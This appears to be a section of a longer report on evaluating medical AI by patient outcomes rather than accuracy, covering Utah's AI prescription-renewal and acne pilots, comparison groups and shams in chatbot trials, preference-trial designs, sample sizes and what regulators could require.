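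## How to evaluate AI care beyond diagnostic accuracy

Most tests of medical AI check whether its answers are correct. But a correct answer helps a patient only if she understands it, accepts it and acts on it for long enough, and the recommended treatment works. Distrust can interfere with any of these steps, and accuracy tests don't measure them.

### From a correct answer to a healthier patient

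Suppose two programs each advise 1,000 patients about high blood pressure. Program A gives sound advice to 950 and program B to 900. With either program, 80% of patients understand the advice, and 60% of those who accept it are still following it six months later. But A is curt and gives no reasons, so only half of the patients who understand its advice accept it, compared with three-quarters for B.

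| Patients remaining | A, sound advice | B, sound advice | A, wrong advice | B, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the advice | 950 | 900 | 50 | 100 |
| Understand it | 760 | 720 | 40 | 80 |
| Accept it | 380 | 540 | 20 | 60 |
| Still follow it after six months | 228 | 324 | 12 | 36 |

An accuracy test would rank program A above program B, but 96 more patients follow sound advice with B. Another 24 follow wrong advice, so B is the better program unless following wrong advice does more than four times as much harm as following sound advice does good. That might be the case if the program were used to decide whether chest pain can wait.

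Six-month results are also incomplete. Patients may feel better without being able to do more, or have side effects that nobody asks about. They may also change how they use other care. A patient content with a program might skip the check-up at which a nurse would have found a new problem, while another might see a doctor sooner because the program prompted her to.

### What researchers have measured so far

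Few studies of language models in medicine test their effects on patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025. Exam-style tasks were used in 1,704 and simulated scenarios in 1,857. The other 1,048 used data from real patients, but only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. Even if all 19 measured something that patients would notice, they would make up 0.4% of the studies. Chen and colleagues used language models to help sort the literature, so the counts may be slightly off, but hardly by enough to matter.

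The evidence in mental health is similar. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (2026), an editorial in *JMIR Mental Health*, cites a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT. Of these studies, 83% had no human participants and three were controlled trials.

Researchers have run more trials of other kinds of AI. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* covers 31 randomised trials with nearly 1.7 million patients, and *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* covers 54 across medicine. The main outcome of a randomised trial may still be something other than the patient's health. In one of the 54, 168 adults with diabetes and depression received motivating messages, and an algorithm adapted the messages for some of them. Daily steps rose by 19% with adapted messages and by 3.9% in the control group, and the reviewers classed the result as positive. Walking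 more is good for people with either condition, but the main outcome was not blood sugar or mood.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah allows companies to test AI that would otherwise break its licensing rules, in return for data. In January 2026 it announced that a program made by Doctronic would renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The program asks patients about their symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

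Better adherence was one of the main reasons for the pilot. Doctronic argued that easier refills would help patients keep taking their medicines, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) lists adherence among the things the pilot was tracking. The benchmarks in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) measure other things:

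| Phase | What physicians review | Benchmarks added in this phase |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement with physicians; successful transmission |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
| All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction; time from request to pharmacy |

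Doctronic must also report complaints and any adverse outcomes it becomes aware of. The third phase includes an annual review of "clinical outcomes", a term the agreement does not define. A patient who collects her tablets, stops taking them and never contacts the company again would not show up in any of the benchmarks.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the first five months of results, which are mostly about agreement between the AI and physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second one reviewed it, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

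The 97% agreement rate overstates how well the program performed. Only renewals that the first physician had held back got a second review, which could raise the rate but not lower it. The physicians also judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so they could not have noticed a symptom it had failed to ask about. They considered 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, which is about 9% of all requests.

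The pilot's critics worry about what happens to patients later. The American College of Physicians wrote to the state's medical board that a refill request can be a chance to find a worsening condition or a complication. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and asked the state to suspend the program. Measuring how often physicians agree with the AI cannot settle this dispute, because a physician who sees the same short questionnaire may make the same mistake as the AI.

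About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most outcomes would be measured later, once safety was better established. Checking safety first is sensible, but the agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group. Without one, even good adherence figures would be hard to interpret, because people who seek out an online refill service may be unusually keen to take their medicines.

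Utah could test fairly cheaply whether renewing prescriptions through AI affects adherence and blood pressure. When more patients ask for renewals than physicians can handle, the state could randomly assign them to the AI or the usual route. Pharmacy records would show on how many of the next 180 days each patient had the drug in hand, and the state could measure blood pressure in a sample of patients.

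A second pilot, which began in October 2026, comes closer to measuring health. In it, Nolla Health lets an AI prescribe creams and other topical acne treatments to patients who upload photographs of their faces. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review, which become lighter as the pilot goes on. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients check in weekly, those who do not improve see a clinician, and the company's monthly reports to the state include "any outcomes they've observed".

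Acne comes and goes, so regression to the mean alone would make many of Nolla's patients look better. Dermatologists could rate the photographs without knowing whether each was taken before or after treatment, which would keep patients' politeness and the company's optimism from affecting the result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) already lets Nolla share anonymised patient data with outside auditors. A comparison group would still be needed to separate the effect of the cream from natural recovery.

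### What a comparison group has to match

A control group should have the same experience as the treated patients except for the thing being tested. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) list time, attention, therapeutic alliance and expectation as influences that researchers have to account for. They add that a control for a chatbot may also need similar notifications, a similar design and a similar amount of conversation.

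The apparent benefit of AI care can vary severalfold depending on the comparison. For example, users of a hypothetical chatbot might improve by eight points on a symptom scale, with three points coming from natural recovery, three from attention and expectation, and two from the therapeutic exercises.

| Comparison group | Its improvement | Chatbot's advantage | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
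| Waiting list | 2 | 6 | Whether the chatbot is better than waiting |
| No treatment and no promise of any | 3 | 5 | Whether it is better than natural recovery |
| Equally engaging chatbot without the exercises | 6 | 2 | Whether the exercises add anything |
| Human therapist | 9 | −1 | Whether it can replace a therapist |

People on the waiting list improve by one point less than people who were promised nothing. People who know that treatment is coming may put off other things that would help, and some are disappointed at having to wait. A waiting list therefore inflates the chatbot's effect in two ways, because it does not control for attention and expectation and because it slightly harms the people on it.

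Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is still useful for testing whether the chatbot is better than no care. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care, and many of them would have no care without a chatbot.

A harder test is to use an active comparator, which is another treatment or activity that patients could reasonably expect to help. The 2026 editorial describes an experiment in which libraries of popular online content did almost as well as purpose-built digital programmes (less than 0.15 standard deviations apart), and participants found the two about equally credible. The trial of ChatMind against ordinary ChatGPT gave a similar result. Researchers also need a third group without treatment, because two treatments with similar results may both be ineffective.

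### How sham treatments fail

A digital sham is a program that looks like the treatment but lacks its supposed active ingredient. Jacqueline Lutz and Lindsay Ayearst, who have been involved in nearly a dozen digital shams, describe two ways shams go wrong (*Placebos and ethics in digital therapeutics*).

A sham treatment can turn out to help patients. In a trial of a digital treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the control group played an engaging word game that took as much time and raised similar expectations. The treatment did better on the main outcome, but the groups did not differ on other measures of symptoms. Lutz and Ayearst think the game may itself have worked as a treatment, because regular, structured activity without distractions is useful practice for someone with ADHD.

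The other is that patients recognize the sham. In a schizophrenia trial, the sham app showed little more than a timer. Afterwards, 38% of people with the sham and 78% of those with the real app correctly guessed which one they had. If everyone had to choose one of the two, 62% of the sham group believed they had the real app, 16 percentage points fewer than in the real-app group. That gap is smaller than the 40-point difference in correct guesses, but big enough to affect how people felt. Some patients also seem to have benefited from the timer, because looking at it distracted them from hallucinations.

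Lutz and Ayearst conclude that low-risk digital treatments should be judged less against shams and more by whether patients engage and improve in ordinary use. They argue that shams can take months to develop, and that the cost falls on small companies that do careful research while unregulated apps spread. They add that patients don't experience "placebo-adjusted effect sizes", which is true of a patient who already feels better. But a health service choosing between buying a licensed chatbot and recommending a free one needs to know how much better the licensed one is, and data from ordinary use can't show that without a comparison group.

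*When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* (Kabrel, 2025) proposes comparing AI therapists with a control chatbot that holds a conversation without using therapeutic techniques. This control could easily fail. If it is warm and attentive, it provides much of what the contextual model regards as therapy, but if it keeps returning to small talk, patients will realise that they have the sham.

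Nobody yet knows which controls chatbot trials use most often. Druart and colleagues plan to find out by collecting every trial since January 2023 in which a language model wrote to patients. Under their protocol, published before any results, two reviewers will classify each control, note whether the trial's researchers justified it, and judge whether it accounts for the placebo response and, separately, for the placebo effect.

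Druart and colleagues also want to see whether trials with weaker controls report more successes. They will count positive and null results instead of comparing effect sizes. This method is rough because a large trial can find a tiny benefit, while a small trial can miss a substantial one.

### Designs that test trust itself

Researchers can study what trust contributes without a sham treatment by keeping the treatment the same and varying what patients know about it or whether they chose it.

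Only a crossed trial, like the Swedish one, can separate the content effect, the label effect and their interaction, but it requires researchers to mislead some patients. It is best used once or twice to settle the scientific question, in large trials where patients consent in advance to being deceived.

A disclosure trial gives every patient the same AI care and varies only the disclosure notice. Where the law requires a notice, researchers can compare two truthful ones. This comparison shows a clinic what it loses or gains by changing the notice's wording. It doesn't show how patients would respond if they believed a human was treating them.

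To include people who dislike AI, researchers should randomise before they offer the service and count those who decline as part of their group.

A preference trial tests the effect of letting patients choose between a human and an AI. In the simplest version, patients with a strong preference get what they want and researchers randomise the rest, but the patients who choose may differ from the others in many ways. In a better version, researchers first randomise patients to a group that may choose or a group that may not, and then randomise the second group to a human or an AI.

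In the following invented example, 40% of patients prefer AI, and the figures are points of improvement.

| Patients | With AI | With a human |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer AI (40%) | 10 | 8 |
| Prefer a human (60%) | 7 | 9 |
| All patients, if they cannot choose | 8.2 | 8.6 |

If every patient gets the source she prefers, the average improvement is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 9 = 9.4 points, which is better than giving everyone the same treatment. Researchers would not have to ask patients in the no-choice group what they prefer. In the choice group, 40% choose AI and improve by 10 points with it. Because patients were randomly assigned to the two groups, the same share of those assigned to AI must prefer it. Patients assigned to AI improve by 8.2 points on average, so those who don't prefer it must average (8.2 − 0.4 × 10) / 0.6 = 7 points. This calculation assumes that choosing has no benefit beyond getting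 the preferred treatment.

A preference trial would be the most useful for Maria's clinic, because it matches a decision the clinic can make and doesn't require anyone to lie.

### How many patients a trial needs

For two equal groups, the standard calculation for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level, is

Patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

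For a non-inferiority trial, *d* is the margin, provided that the two treatments are equally good.

| Question | Difference in standard deviations | Patients per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI no worse than a human by more than the margin? | 0.30 | 175 | 350 |
| Does the AI label change the outcome? | 0.10 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| Does the label effect depend on who wrote the content? | 0.10 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

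Detecting the interaction in the last row takes four times as many patients as detecting a label effect of the same size. Researchers estimate one label effect from the patients who received human content and another from those who received AI content. Each estimate uses half of the patients, which doubles its variance (the square of its standard error). The interaction is the difference between the two estimates, so their variances add, which doubles the variance again.

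These totals are optimistic. If AI feedback is worse by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly the estimate in the Swedish trial, it is only 0.20 from the margin, and each group needs about 390 patients instead of 175. If 45% of patients give no final score, as happened in the Swedish feedback groups, researchers must recruit about 320 per group to end up with 175. Patients who share a therapist also tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information.

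Other choices reduce the number of patients a trial needs. If patients' scores at the start correlate at 0.6 with their scores at the end, adjusting for the starting scores cuts the requirement by 36%, from 1,570 per group to about 1,000. Outcomes that software records automatically cost almost nothing to collect. To detect a notice that lowers the share of patients who finish a programme from 50% to 45%, a trial needs about 1,560 per group. A large online service could recruit that many patients, though no single clinic could. The Indian crisis helpline, for example, handled more than 7,000 conversations a month.

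Researchers should choose the margin as carefully as the sample. In the Swedish trial, 0.30 standard deviations was about a quarter of the treatment's advantage over the waiting list. Many chatbots have a much smaller effect than that treatment. The 2026 editorial cites a meta-analysis of 39 trials in which chatbots improved depression and anxiety by about 0.3 standard deviations. If researchers compared a new program with one of those chatbots and allowed the same margin, the program could pass even if it had no effect. The margin should therefore be a fraction of the comparison treatment's demonstrated benefit.

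### Why equal scores do not make treatments interchangeable

Kabrel argues that AI and human therapy would not be interchangeable even if a well-designed trial with a sensible margin showed that they reduce symptoms equally on average. Therapists also aim to prevent relapse, but chatbot trials often last only six to eight weeks, so Kabrel asks for at least six to twelve months of follow-up. The trials mostly enrol people with mild or moderate symptoms who volunteered online, whereas patients in ordinary clinics may arrive in crisis, have several disorders or be unsure whether they want treatment.

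Like Brünahl, Kabrel stresses the importance of repairing conflicts between patient and therapist, and adds that therapy helps some patients form closer relationships or make sense of a painful past. Kabrel doubts that chatbots can bring about such changes, and notes that they have no licence or professional responsibility.

The arguments about follow-up and participants are the most convincing, because researchers can test them and the results could support or contradict them. The argument about deeper change sets a standard that human therapy rarely has to meet. Kabrel accepts that human therapists do not always achieve such change, and trials of human therapy also rely mainly on symptom scores. If deeper change matters, researchers should measure it in both AI and human therapy.

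In the preference example, patients who could not choose improved by 8.2 points with AI and 8.6 with a human, a gap too small for most trials to detect. Yet each patient improved by two points more with the source they preferred. If a health service replaced therapists with chatbots because the averages were similar, the 60% of patients who preferred a human would be worse off.

### What to measure

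Researchers can measure trust and its consequences with a short list of items. This is one possible set:

| Item | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | Before treatment and again after two or three weeks | Opinions about AI in general may change once patients have used it |
| Believed source | Midway and at the end | A label cannot have its full effect on patients who doubt it |
| Therapeutic alliance | Every week or two | Researchers can check whether alliance changes before symptoms do |
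| Observed adherence | Throughout | Patients overstate it, perhaps more to a human than to a program |
| Symptoms and daily functioning, as patients report them | Before, during and after | These are the reasons people seek treatment |
| Negative effects | Throughout, with a fixed list and an open question | Patients may not volunteer them, and researchers may not look |
| Dependence on the tool | At the end and some weeks after access stops | Improvement may last only as long as the tool is available |
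| Long-term results and use of other care | After 6 and 12 months | Novelty wears off, and some patients relapse |

Researchers need to ask patients midway through treatment whether they believe their care comes from a person or an AI, because guesses made at the end may depend on how well the patients did. Since the question itself can raise doubts, researchers could ask only a random half of the patients and compare their outcomes with those of the other half.

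Comparisons of alliance scores between humans and AI require caution, because the questionnaires may not measure the same thing for both. The scores are more useful for comparing patients of the same program before and after a change, such as a new notice.

Adherence records should count the activities that make up the treatment. The 2026 editorial asks whether a "dose" of a digital treatment is minutes, sessions, completed modules or something else. For Maria, the closest measure would be a weekly record of the feared situations she entered, with the date and what happened each time.

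High use can be a warning sign of dependence. The editorial cites data from more than 6,000 young Americans, whose median use of generative AI apps was under a minute a day, but a small group spent over 40 minutes a day. An average would hide that group. Researchers could ask patients how they felt on days without the tool and whether they had put off seeing friends or a clinician. The surest test of dependence is to end access on a date patients know in advance and measure their symptoms a month later, with a human on call for anyone who gets worse.

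The editorial notes that trials of digital mental health tools have no agreed system for negative effects like the one for drug trials. It recommends that researchers define adverse events in advance, including inappropriate replies to a crisis, and decide when somebody should intervene. Some harms build up slowly over long conversations, so researchers also need to read samples of complete conversations and not rely on symptom questionnaires alone.

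### Reporting guidelines and regulators

Checklists for reporting studies of AI include SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, CONSORT-AI for finished trials, and DECIDE-AI for early tests of decision support in clinics. Reviewers use them to grade published studies, as in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025). Druart and colleagues point out that existing guidance, such as the CONSORT version for digital health, does not help researchers choose a control that suits their question.

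The editorial recommends that papers specify the model, its instructions, the safety filters and the interface instead of just "we tested ChatGPT", because a result for one combination may not hold for another. Models can also change during a trial, as they did in the Swedish one. For human oversight, the editorial recommends specifying who reviews what, when they step in and what they have the authority to change.

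Reports on trust should also include the exact words used to tell patients who or what was treating them, and how many patients believed it. Both are easy to add, and without them a reader cannot tell whether a trial tested openly artificial care.

Regulators have not settled on the evidence they want for AI that treats patients. Slides prepared for Utah's medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list four possible models for the long term:

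- AI works under the supervision of a physician.
- AI earns a licence in stages, much as a doctor does, with a monitored "digital residency".
- Companies supply evidence from structured trials.
- Regulators monitor each system throughout its life, including its adverse outcomes and any drift in its performance.

Only the third model would routinely produce a comparison group. The first two check the AI against physicians, which is how Utah's pilots began. The fourth could detect a decline but not show whether patients were ever better off than with ordinary care. Utah has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data and asked the board to help assess about 40 further proposals. The state could require a randomly chosen comparison group and at least one outcome that patients would notice as conditions of the exemption from licensing rules. Companies that want to enter the market have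 a strong reason to agree, and the state will have less leverage once these services are part of ordinary care.
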